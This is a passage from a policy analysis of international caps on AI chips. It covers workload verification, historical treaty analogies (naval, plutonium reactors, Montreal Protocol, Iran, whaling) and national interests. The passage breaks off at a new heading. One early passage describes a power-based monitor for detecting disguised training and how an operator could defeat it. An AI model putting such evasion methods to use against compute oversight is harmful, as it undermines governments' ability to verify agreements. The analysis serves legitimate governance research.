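Lifland says auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company declares, and that the company is not using hidden chips. Inspectors enforcing a stock cap also have to look for hidden chips, but they don't need to know what the declared ones are doing.

Early results on telling training from inference are promising. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around a power cable to record a GPU's current over 23.4 hours. Software that had learned only the patterns of idling and permitted inference then looked for anything unusual. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It also flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training that Kimpson tried to disguise in five ways. These results are evidence against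 Scher and Thiergart's doubts that power measurements could reliably expose a disguised job.

The test was small, however, and the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a million chips would produce more than 100,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them. An operator could also defeat the monitor by secretly training a model while the monitor was still learning what normal work looks like. Because the monitor is designed to detect training, the test did not show whether inspectors could tell practice attempts from answers to customers, which are both inference.

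A rule that allowed only inference, and only with approved models, would be easier to check. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the work or use cryptographic proofs that a calculation was done as declared, as Lui (2026) describes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. Plan A would start with such a rule and allow verified training later. Lui warns against relying on inference-only verification alone, because checking training, though harder, would let some training continue. That matters to ordinary businesses because recommender systems, for example, learn from people's recent clicks and would gradually get worse under a ban on all training.

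Most of these tools are still at the research stage. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed sensors, cryptographic proofs and recomputation at a workshop that FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, describes in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Scher and colleagues expect that secure monitoring built into new chips would take two to five years to develop. The rules are unsettled too. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht argues that nobody knows how governments would carry out a deliberate slowdown.

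An agreement to limit use could cost users more than a cap if it is signed before the verification tools are ready. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. In the earlier worked example, at an elasticity of 1, switching off three-quarters of the chips for four months would cost slightly more than a full year under a cap that halved supply.

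### The cost of inspection and lost secrecy

Once the tools worked, inspection would be cheap relative to the industry. At $300,000 per inspector, twenty inspectors at each of 1,000 data centers would cost $6 billion a year, less than 1% of yearly AI investment. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Even if monitoring and repeated calculations used up a tenth of the chips' capacity, the net loss in the worked example would be only about 0.5% of spending on inference.

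Secrets would be harder to protect. Companies would have to show their training code to inspectors from a rival country, and some data centers hold military or medical information. The MIRI draft would forbid inspectors from removing data and would allow more automated checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues accept that secrets could still leak, and that countries might see different rules for different sites as unfair.

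### Counting chips or checking their use

In Larsen and Dean's example, a limit on use would slow capabilities work more than halving the company's chips would, even if auditors missed some of the research. Halving the chips, with research and customer service cut in equal proportion, would reduce capabilities work from 66% to 33% of the company's original compute and customer service from 19% to about 10%. Their plan would reduce capabilities work to 20% and raise customer service to 51%. If auditors missed research equal to 6% of the company's compute, the error rate Larsen and Dean think is achievable, capabilities work would be 26%. The company would have to hide more than 13% before halving its chips slowed the work more.

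The accuracy of inspections matters much more for a ban on individual training runs, as in the MIRI draft, than for a limit on each company's research share. A developer could complete a banned run in 90 days with 325 H100-equivalents, about 0.003% of a national stock of 10 million. A cap on the total stock would not prevent such a run either.

A stock cap limits what a country could do if the agreement collapsed, and inspectors only have to count chips, but it leaves users with less inference. A use-based limit can avoid most of that loss if governments let foreign inspectors examine the work in their data centers and trust them to recognize disguised research.

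## Past treaties that froze costly stocks or production

Governments have previously agreed to limit expensive equipment or shut down a whole line of production. Five agreements offer the closest comparisons with a chip cap: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, an American-Russian agreement on plutonium reactors, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the Iran nuclear deal of 2015 and the moratorium on commercial whaling. They help show whether states will give up large civilian benefits for a common goal, or accept only limits that save money, come with payment or leave people with a substitute.

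### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had plans for battleships and battlecruisers that strained their budgets. The US Navy's planners wanted limits high enough for building to continue, with a million tons each for the American and British fleets and 600,000 for the Japanese, according to a history lecture from Kansas State University. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, instead proposed that building stop immediately.

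Hughes opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by admitting that governments could not abandon their building programs "without heavy loss". But he argued that if construction continued, each new ship would lead a rival to build another (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). The United States had already spent about $330 million, roughly 0.4% of its GDP, on the 15 unfinished ships it offered to scrap. By the earlier estimate, a sudden chip freeze would strand $680 billion, about 2% of American GDP today, although part of that loss would fall on other countries.

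The table compares Hughes's offer, as reported by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), with the final treaty.

| | Tons to scrap or cancel under Hughes's offer | Tons kept in 1922 | Ceiling for replacement ships |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 846,000 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 583,000 | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 449,000 | 301,320 | 315,000 |

The treaty's ceilings applied to replacement ships (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). Britain and France could therefore start above their limits and come down as old ships retired. Governments had six months to make most surplus ships unfit for war and eighteen months to finish scrapping them.

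Several exceptions made the terms easier to accept. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, so the treaty let the United States finish two more ships and Britain build two. To save money, each country could also turn two condemned ships into aircraft carriers. These conversions helped develop the carrier, which later replaced the battleship. *Akagi* and *Kaga*, two Japanese carriers that began as capital ships, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

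Taxpayers lost what they had spent on the unfinished ships, but they no longer had to pay to complete and run them. The US Navy secretary expected to save $70 million in the next year's budget, according to the New Zealand Herald's *The Naval Holiday* (1922). The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that moderates in Japan accepted the cuts because an arms race would burden the economy. But shipyards and armor makers lost business, and when Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, it had to buy some of its armor plate from Czechoslovakia.

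*Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) argues that the treaty mostly confirmed decisions governments had already made. Japan's navy minister, for example, had seen "no chance" of building the fleet he had planned. Costlow, a former Pentagon official who is skeptical of arms control, adds that Britain and Japan signed partly because they knew American shipyards could outbuild theirs.

The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, so diplomats and naval attachés monitored the scrapping of warships. In December 1922, according to the press report *Naval Armaments*, the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that Japan had stopped work on four capital ships and partly dismantled eleven, although the treaty did not take effect until the following August. Compliance was worse with smaller ships. Japan and Italy later built cruisers that secretly exceeded the 10,000-ton limit.

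Because the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the navies competed by building those instead. In the late 1920s, Time magazine counted 25 large new cruisers in the five navies, 14 of them British. At the magazine's price of about $10 million each, they would have cost $250 million, three-quarters of what the United States had spent on its abandoned capital ships.

The prospect of further limits also discouraged building. Costlow reports that Congress hesitated to pay for warships that a later treaty might scrap, and that American building fell behind Japan's. Investors in data centers might likewise hold back if they feared governments would later lower a chip cap.

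The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text on NavWeaps), signed in London in 1930, extended the pause in building capital ships through 1936. But many Japanese officers resented a ratio that allowed Japan three tons for every five American tons. Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, after holding down the most expensive part of the naval race for about 14 years.

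### Reactors that heated two cities

By 1992, Russia had shut down ten of the 13 reactors that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. The other three also supplied heat and electricity to Seversk and Zheleznogorsk, two closed cities in Siberia with nearly 300,000 residents and winter temperatures as low as −40 degrees. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the Zheleznogorsk reactor supplied 98% of its city's electricity and 60% of its heat. The three reactors together produced up to 1.2 tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for about 300 weapons.

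Russia promised in 1994 to close its plutonium-producing reactors by 2000, but the agreement never took effect because Russia and the United States could not agree on who would pay for other sources of heat and power. A 1997 agreement let the reactors keep running but required Russia to keep the new plutonium out of weapons and to modify the reactors by the end of 2000 so that they stopped making weapons-grade material (text published by NTI, 1997). The United States spent $42.5 million studying the modification, which ran into technical and political obstacles. *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium* argues that more independent peer review would have prevented some of the trouble.

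In 2003, the United States agreed instead to pay to refurbish an old coal plant in Seversk and build a new one in Zheleznogorsk. Russia would pay to run the plants and decommission the reactors. By 2004, the expected construction cost had risen from $466 million to as much as $1 billion. GAO pointed out that Russia had little reason to control costs because the United States had promised to cover them. The State Department still opposed asking Russia for a share of the cost, because a missed payment could delay the reactor closures.

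Published totals for the American contribution differ. Bellona's *Seversk plutonium reactors to shut down ahead of schedule* (2008) gives $926 million, while Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor* gives $728 million. These totals equal $2,400 to $3,100 per resident of the two cities. Canada offered 9 million Canadian dollars (Digges 2005), and Britain offered $20 million.

Monitors visited closed reactors in the United States and Russia to make sure they stayed shut, according to NNSA's *Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement*. American monitors also checked that Russia kept the new plutonium in storage. Access was sensitive even though the United States was paying. Russia turned down a $21 million program of American safety improvements after the two sides failed to agree on how much background information American workers would have to provide. It also rejected measures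 that could have cut plutonium output by up to 25% while the reactors were still running. A State Department official thought Russia did not want American monitors in its working reactors.

The program tied steps in closing the reactors to progress on the new plants, according to the US Department of Energy's *FY 2011 Congressional Budget*. The two Seversk reactors closed in April and June 2008, more than six months early. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (2010), the last reactor closed on April 15, 2010. That was almost ten years after the original deadline. The panel's *Plutonium from last Russian production reactors* (2008) puts the plutonium made since 1994 at 18 tonnes, enough for about 4,500 weapons at GAO's rate of plutonium per weapon.

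The 1997 agreement worked like a use-based limit for 13 years. The reactors kept heating the cities while monitors tracked the plutonium they produced. Plutonium is easier to lock away than the results of AI research, which a company can copy in seconds.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and foam and to clean electronics. Wealthy countries agreed to freeze both at the 1986 level from 1989 and to halve them within about ten years. The parties later agreed to phase out CFCs by 1996 in wealthy countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

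The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, much as a chip cap would weight each processor by its speed. A tonne of CFC-113, a cleaning fluid, counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. The limits apply to newly produced chemicals and not to equipment already in use, so people could keep their working refrigerators. This makes the protocol more like a limit on chip production than a cap on stocks.

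The Montreal Protocol's cost was small compared with its expected benefit. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original cuts would cost the United States between $20 billion and $30 billion through 2075 and prevent trillions of dollars' worth of harm, mostly deaths from skin cancer. Environment Canada's 1997 evaluation put the worldwide cost of the full phase-out at $235 billion from 1987 to 2060, or about $3 billion a year, which was 0.01% of world GDP at the time.

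Substitutes kept down the cost of phasing out CFCs. Some electronics makers switched to water-based cleaning and saved money. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, got only about 2% of its revenue from them and could sell the replacements. One family of replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

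Under the Montreal Protocol, companies and consumers in wealthy countries paid for their own switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Developing countries that used little of them got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 wealthy countries set up a fund to cover developing countries' added costs. China and India joined only after that. Donors had contributed about $5 billion by 2023. The protocol also allowed exemptions for uses that were essential to health or safety and had no good alternative, such as asthma inhalers, which remained exempt into the 2010s.

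The United States gave CFC producers and importers tradable allowances based on their past output. As supplies shrank and prices rose, the companies stood to collect a scarcity rent, so Congress taxed CFCs at $1.37 a pound from 1990 and later raised the rate. If governments could not agree to auction chip allowances and gave them away instead, they could tax chips in the same way.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own figures and face no routine inspections, but they may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Scientists independently check these figures by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. A hidden data center releases no such chemical, so chip inspectors would have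 to rely on weaker signs, such as heat, power use and sales records.

Every UN member has joined the protocol, CFC production has almost ended and the ozone layer is recovering.

### Iran's centrifuges

The Iran nuclear deal is the closest of the five to a cap on an installed stock of machines. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power plants or for bombs, and Iran had installed about 19,000 of them. In 2015 it agreed with the United States, China, Russia and three European powers to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 for ten years. It also agreed to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to at most 300, and to stay within that limit for 15 years.

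The Iran nuclear deal limited the design of Iran's centrifuges as well as their number. Iran could enrich uranium only with the IR-1, its oldest model, and had to restrict its testing of newer ones. Without that rule, Iran could have filled its quota with centrifuges several times as productive. A chip cap measured in H100-equivalents avoids this problem without requiring anyone to stop designing better chips.

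Iran lost little civilian energy under the 2015 nuclear deal, because its only nuclear power plant ran on Russian fuel. The country could still make medical isotopes and do some research. In return for Iran's limits on its nuclear program, other governments lifted sanctions on Iranian oil and banks. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could use about $50 billion of its foreign assets as a result, and Iran's economy grew by more than 12% in the following year, mostly through oil. The relief cost the American government almost nothing, since most of the money already belonged to Iran.

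Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency kept cameras and inspectors at the country's enrichment sites and monitored the supply chain back to the uranium mines. The agency expected the extra work to cost about €9 million a year. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the deal allowed up to 24 days to settle the dispute.

The inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and by mid-2025 had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites that June, and the European parties triggered the return of UN sanctions in September.

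The United States could reimpose sanctions on its own, so the Iran nuclear deal did not survive a change of president. American funding for coal plants in Siberia was harder to reverse, because once the plant in Zheleznogorsk was built, its heat no longer depended on American politics.

### The whaling moratorium

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to seven to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The annual catch had already fallen from more than 60,000 whales around 1960 to fewer than 15,000, because whalers had killed so many and vegetable and mineral oils had replaced most whale oil.

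An earlier limit on whaling failed partly because of its unit. Until 1972, the International Whaling Commission set its Antarctic quota in blue whale units, which counted one blue whale as two fin whales or six sei whales. A blue whale gave the most oil for the hunting effort, so fleets pursued the largest and rarest animals first. Fleets also raced each other for a shared total, because the commission set no national quotas. A chip cap with a poorly chosen unit would likewise push buyers toward whichever chips the unit undercounted.

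No fund compensated whalers after the moratorium, but the rules had large exceptions. Indigenous communities in places such as Alaska and Greenland could keep hunting for their own needs. Governments could also issue permits for scientific whaling, and Japan used them from 1987 to catch hundreds of whales a year and sell the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic program did not qualify as science.

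A member could also escape the ban altogether by objecting within 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did. The United States persuaded Japan to drop its objection by threatening to cut its fishing rights in American waters, but Japan lost those rights within a few years anyway as American boats took over the fisheries. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation and began hunting again in 2006. Japan left in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters.

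The International Whaling Commission relied mainly on governments to report their own catches. Soviet fleets left about 180,000 whales out of their reports between 1948 and 1973, and the full extent became known only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The commission's moratorium still stopped most commercial whaling, but it did not stop the countries that most wanted to continue, even though the industry was small by then.

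### What offset the losses

| Agreement | Trend before the limit | Civilian loss | What offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty | Large building programs | Shipyard work | Lower naval budgets |
| Plutonium reactors | Most already closed | Heat and power for two cities | American-funded coal plants |
| Montreal Protocol | Growth of a few percent a year | CFCs in many products | Substitutes, delays and a fund |
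| Iran deal | Growth of about a third a year until 2013 | Very little | Sanctions relief |
| Whaling moratorium | Falling catches | Whaling jobs and meat | Other foods and oils |

No state in these cases gave up a large civilian benefit without a replacement or a payment. The Montreal Protocol went furthest, because it closed an industry whose products were in most homes in wealthy countries, but those households still had refrigeration. Russia kept making plutonium it had promised not to use, because stopping would have cut off heat to two cities.

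These cases cannot show how large a loss states would accept if the danger seemed great enough, because any treaty that required too large a loss would have gone unsigned and so would not be on the list. In 2020, governments closed much of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19, and world output shrank by about 3%. But each government chose this for itself and could reverse it within weeks. To join a treaty, governments would have to accept a lasting loss to prevent a danger that many of them doubt.

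Scher (2025), one of the MIRI draft's writers, acknowledges this difficulty in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Scher points out that people do not yet see AI as dangerous the way they see nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and that private companies own most of it. Scher's main reason for optimism is that a superintelligent AI that nobody can control would also kill the people who built it, so a country would gain nothing by having one. That argument could persuade a government to give up such a system, but it gives no reason to give up the ordinary chatbots and coding agents that a chip cap would also restrict.

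### Where AI chips fit

Like the battleships limited by the naval treaty, AI chips are expensive and countable, and rivals buy them partly because others do. A chip cap would also take effect with many projects half-built, as the treaty did. But battleships earned no revenue, so canceling one saved its owner money, whereas canceling a data center would mean giving up the profit its investors expect from paying customers.

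The naval comparison fits chips used for research better than chips that serve customers. AI companies spend heavily on research partly to keep up with each other, so they might welcome a mutual limit that let them spend less. Larsen and Dean's plan to shift chips from research to customers would use that common interest. Spending is still accelerating, but if AI services became unprofitable and investors wanted to stop building anyway, a stock cap would fit the naval case much more closely.

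Like Seversk's reactors, AI chips do useful and dangerous work at the same time. But the cities needed a roughly constant supply of heat, and two coal plants could provide it. Demand for AI chips may grow three- to sevenfold a year, and only other chips can meet it. Compensation would also be far larger, since $680 billion is more than 700 times either estimate of what the United States spent on the coal plants.

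The AI chip industry is also much larger than the CFC industry was. Analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to reach $411 billion this fiscal year, about 40 times the roughly $10 billion that Scher gives for the CFC market, or around 14 times after adjusting for inflation. Scher compares the CFC market with Nvidia's stock-market value, which was $4 trillion in August 2025, but a company's value is not comparable with a year's sales. Nvidia also depends on AI chips for most of its income, while DuPont could lose its CFC business with little effect on the company.

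Inference-only chips could be the closest equivalent to a CFC substitute. If engineers could make chips that served customers well but were useless for training, Nvidia could sell them in place of unrestricted ones, as DuPont sold new refrigerants in place of CFCs. There is not yet an inference-only chip that inspectors could trust, and even a perfect one could run AI agents that do research. The Montreal Protocol began before all the CFC substitutes were ready, but it started with a freeze and gave industry years to develop them.

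Payment in kind might help bring in countries with few chips. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. At the earlier estimate of $1.1 million a year for a rack with about 180 H100-equivalents, providing a million H100-equivalents would cost about $6 billion a year, more than donors gave to the Montreal fund in three decades. The United States and China could hardly buy each other's consent this way, and no outside power could afford to pay them. Each would therefore have to value the other's restraint more than the chip use it gave up.

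A chip cap is easier to accept than a frozen fleet or a closed reactor because better software could let the same chips serve about three times as many tasks each year. A freeze would therefore leave today's AI users with at least as much as they have now, and probably more. A steep reduction would be more like shutting the reactors before the coal plants were ready. The losses under a freeze would fall mainly on investors and on people who would have benefited from more chips but do not yet know it.

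### Growth and withdrawal

The old treaties' timetables are a poor guide for chips because efficiency improves so quickly. Hughes proposed a ten-year pause in building capital ships, and tonnage remained a fair measure of a battle fleet over that period. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a frozen stock of chips could do about 59,000 times as much work. Even if progress slowed early, a ten-year limit would stop restraining research long before it expired.

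Changing a treaty's limits often requires a procedure that governments cannot easily block or escape. Members of the Montreal Protocol review the science at least every four years, and a two-thirds vote can tighten every member's limits on chemicals already covered, without new ratification. The whaling commission could also change its limits by vote, but members that objected were not bound. The Montreal procedure would work better for a chip cap that needed revising every year, though a country with millions of chips might refuse to join if others could outvote it.

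Withdrawal from a chip cap would also be more dangerous than withdrawal from a naval treaty. Building a battleship took about three years, so Japan's two years' notice gave its rivals some time to respond. If chip sales grow by 75% a year from about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, manufacturers will add about 58 million in 2027 and 101 million in 2028. That would raise the world's stock from about 53 million to about 212 million in two years, and a country with data centers ready could install new chips within weeks. Two years' notice would protect other countries only if inspectors kept control of chip production until the notice period ended.

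The treaties also handled surplus equipment differently. The naval powers destroyed most of their unwanted ships, while Iran put thousands of centrifuges into storage under seal and was later able to reinstall machines. Chip owners would accept storage more readily than destruction because they could get their chips back if the agreement ended. But a state that broke the agreement could also retrieve them. Storing the chips in a third country would make retrieval harder, and Iran sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia for the same reason.

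## What the main states stand to lose and gain

Japanese officers came to resent their country's share of the interwar naval limits, and governments would argue over their shares of a chip cap too. For most governments, how the total is divided would matter more than its size.

If the world kept the roughly 53 million H100-equivalents expected at the end of 2026, about 40 million would be in the United States, 5 million in China and 8 million elsewhere. The table divides the same total in four ways, using rough 2026 figures for population and GDP. The equal ceilings give the United States and China half of their combined stock each and leave other countries' stocks unchanged.

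| Allocation rule | United States | China | All others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Freeze at present shares | 40 million | 5 million | 8 million |
| Equal ceilings for the US and China | 22.5 million | 22.5 million | 8 million |
| By GDP | 14 million | 9 million | 30 million |
| By population | 2 million | 9 million | 42 million |

Only the freeze would let the United States keep all its chips, but it would hold China at an eighth of the American stock. If chips were allocated by GDP, adjusting GDP for differences in prices between countries, as economists often do, would cut the American share from 14 million chips to about 8 million and raise China's to more than 10 million.

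A ceiling permits a country to hold chips but doesn't supply them. If the United States and China each had a ceiling of 22.5 million H100-equivalents, American owners would have to switch off 17.5 million at once, while China could not fill its quota for years unless the United States let it buy American chips. Equal ceilings of 40 million would require no American cuts. China added roughly 3 million in 2026, and at that pace it would need about a decade to reach 40 million. Until then, the United States would keep its lead despite the equal ceilings. The drawback is that the permitted world total would rise to 88 million.

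Plan A, the US-China deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, would also spread chips more evenly. The research group Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that the American share would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. The paper raises the concern that this would leave China much better placed to win a race if the deal broke down.

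If countries could trade allowances, allocating them by population would mostly move money between countries. The United States would need to buy about 38 million allowances to keep its chips running. An H100-equivalent in a GB200 rack costs about $6,100 a year. If scarcity raised its earnings to twice that cost, an allowance would be worth the extra $6,100 a year, and the United States would pay about $230 billion a year, or 0.7% of its GDP.

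### The United States

The Trump administration wants other countries to use American AI. In March 2026, it withdrew a draft rule that would have required licenses for large chip purchases worldwide. Under the draft, buyers of more than 200,000 GB300 chips would have needed security guarantees from their governments and matching investments in American AI, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department opened a program to help groups of American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software abroad. The White House has also taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which does not limit either country's chips.

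American companies would lose growth under a cap, but they would collect most of the scarcity rent. Epoch AI estimates that five of them owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In the earlier example of a cap that halved supply, customers lost $139 billion of value a year, and chip owners received $100 billion of that as rent. If Americans did half of the buying and owned three-quarters of the chips, American customers would lose $69 billion and American owners would gain $75 billion. The country would gain about $6 billion a year overall, as an oil exporter can when OPEC cuts production.

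That result depends on a freeze at present shares, and it leaves out stranded investment and slower research. Equal ceilings would remove much of the rent. Either way, American customers would be worse off unless the government taxed the rent and returned the money.

Many Americans who take the risks of AI seriously still oppose giving up the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must keep their current lead over China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, calls for slower progress and coordination with China, but he wants to keep export controls and considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. These arguments count heavily against equal ceilings but less against a freeze, which would preserve the American lead in chips.

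Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Lifland proposes that the United States first pause AI research to show China that it is serious, then resume slowly if negotiations fail.

### China

China's government wants AI in most of the economy, and in 2025 it set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A freeze would make those agents much harder to supply, because China would have about 4 H100-equivalents for every 1,000 people, compared with about 115 in the United States.

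Chinese companies would at first lose less revenue than American ones because they earn less from AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply disruptions. A treaty that guaranteed China a steady supply of chips could therefore be worth more to Beijing than a high cap it lacked the chips to reach.

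ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), including capacity rented through the cloud, compared with roughly 2 million on its territory at the end of 2025. A freeze that counted chips by location would leave the rented chips outside China's quota, but their foreign owners could still raise prices or cut off access.

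China's strongest reason to accept a cap would be fear of losing the AI race. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says Chinese leaders probably think time is on their side and don't take the loss of human control very seriously. He expects them to become more interested in a deal if they conclude they cannot catch up. But China leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots, so its leaders may not see a temporary American lead in AI models as decisive.

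Smuggling could block a deal that both governments wanted. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's stock. The estimate from the Malaysian customs records alone is roughly 100,000. Kokotajlo warns that Beijing may not know where these smuggled chips are and so could not prove that it was complying.

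### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan would lose sales under a cap but gain importance as a place to enforce it, because TSMC makes most of the leading chips there. AI accelerators brought in just under a fifth of the company's revenue in 2025. If a freeze had cut orders for them by 70%, TSMC would have lost about an eighth of that year's revenue. The share at risk has probably grown since then.

Taiwan's government is planning for growth. In January 2026, it reached a trade deal with the United States under which Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in production there. Some Taiwanese also see the world's dependence on their chips as protection against a Chinese attack, so they could object to a cap on security grounds.

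Inspectors would need to work in Taiwan's factories even though China does not recognize Taiwan as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency set a precedent for this. It has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades, although Taiwan is not a member, under an agreement that also includes the United States.

South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips and could sell more ordinary memory if those orders fell. But its government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and in 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply it with more than 260,000 GPUs, which amount to about 650,000 H100-equivalents if they are all B200s or B300s. South Korea's share of the present world total would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents if caps were set in proportion to GDP, enough for all of these GPUs, but only 330,000 if they were set in proportion to population.

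### States that build data centers for export

Gulf governments are offering cheap energy and capital to attract AI companies. Fudan University reports that Washington approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE agreed to remove Huawei equipment and pledged to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI over ten years.

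The UAE's plans are much larger than those first shipments. A campus planned in Abu Dhabi would use five gigawatts, enough for roughly 5 million H100-equivalents after allowing for cooling. If the present world total were divided among countries, the UAE's share would be about 250,000 by GDP or 70,000 by population. A freeze would also probably leave most of the campus unused, since the chips have not arrived.

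Exporters would therefore want chips to count toward the quotas of the countries whose customers use them. A treaty could allow this in limited cases. Japan, for example, might assign 100,000 units of its quota to a named site in Abu Dhabi if the other parties agreed. But the UAE would physically control the chips in a crisis. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also warns that adversaries may target data centers to harm their rivals. Customers of Gulf data centers already face some of that risk. Epoch AI concluded in April that the war in Iran could slow data-center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

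### Countries that mostly buy AI

Countries that buy most of their AI from abroad would pay higher prices and receive little of the rent. If their customers spend $50 billion of the $200 billion in the earlier example, halving supply would cost those customers $35 billion a year, and $25 billion of that would go to chip owners in other countries.

Many of these governments want more chips of their own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's changing rules give its partners reason not to depend on AI infrastructure they don't control. At a summit in India in February 2026, dozens of governments endorsed wider access to AI, including through a voluntary charter. A freeze would instead leave about 190 countries with 8 million H100-equivalents between them.

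Pooling resources would help middle powers somewhat. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that they share data, computing facilities and the expensive first stage of training. They could then specialize in reliable AI for demanding industries instead of trying to match the leaders' scale. This strategy would suit a world with chip caps, but the members would still need enough quota for a shared site.

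These countries would get the same protection from an AI disaster as everyone else without giving up a lead. They would also have some leverage, because a cap would fail if enough of them hosted uncounted data centers. A share of auction revenue would give them a better reason to join.

### Telling military from civilian use

According to a theory that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed in 2023 and checked against 24 technologies, arms control is hardest when a weapon looks like a civilian product that businesses use widely. Inspectors need closer access to catch cheating when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access can expose secrets unrelated to the agreement when armies and businesses both use the technology widely.

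Warships look different from cargo ships, so the naval powers could check limits on them without inspectors. Uranium plants look much the same whether the fuel is for reactors or bombs, but few industries use them, so many governments let inspectors in. Anti-satellite weapons are harder to limit because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one, and because both armies and businesses depend on satellites. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on banning such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

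AI chips have some features of uranium plants and some of satellites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to the large clusters that train leading models. These clusters need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide, but their chips may serve customers, spies and soldiers alike.

Under a stock cap, inspectors would not have to tell these uses apart, but counting chips would still reveal secrets, such as how much computing power a country could mobilize in a war. Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail, mainly because inspectors would have to examine the software. Their 24 cases exclude components such as microprocessors, so their theory does not directly predict whether a chip count would fail.

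A technology can also become easier or harder to limit. In 1967, when satellites had few uses, governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without arranging any inspections. Missiles were hard to limit in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union launched them and space rockets from similar pads, and talks on a missile freeze failed. They became easier to limit once they were in silos, where satellites could tell them apart from space rockets, and the two superpowers agreed on limits in the 1970s. Inference-only chips or separate military data centers could likewise make AI chips easier to limit, but inspections become more sensitive as more businesses depend on AI.

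Better inspections don't guarantee agreement. Daley points out that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a full nuclear test ban, but the United States asked for seven. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests. Daley expects a similar cycle for AI, in which fear of spying leads one side to restrict access, the other side demands more access because it is still uncertain, and that demand increases the fear.

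### Chips as hostages

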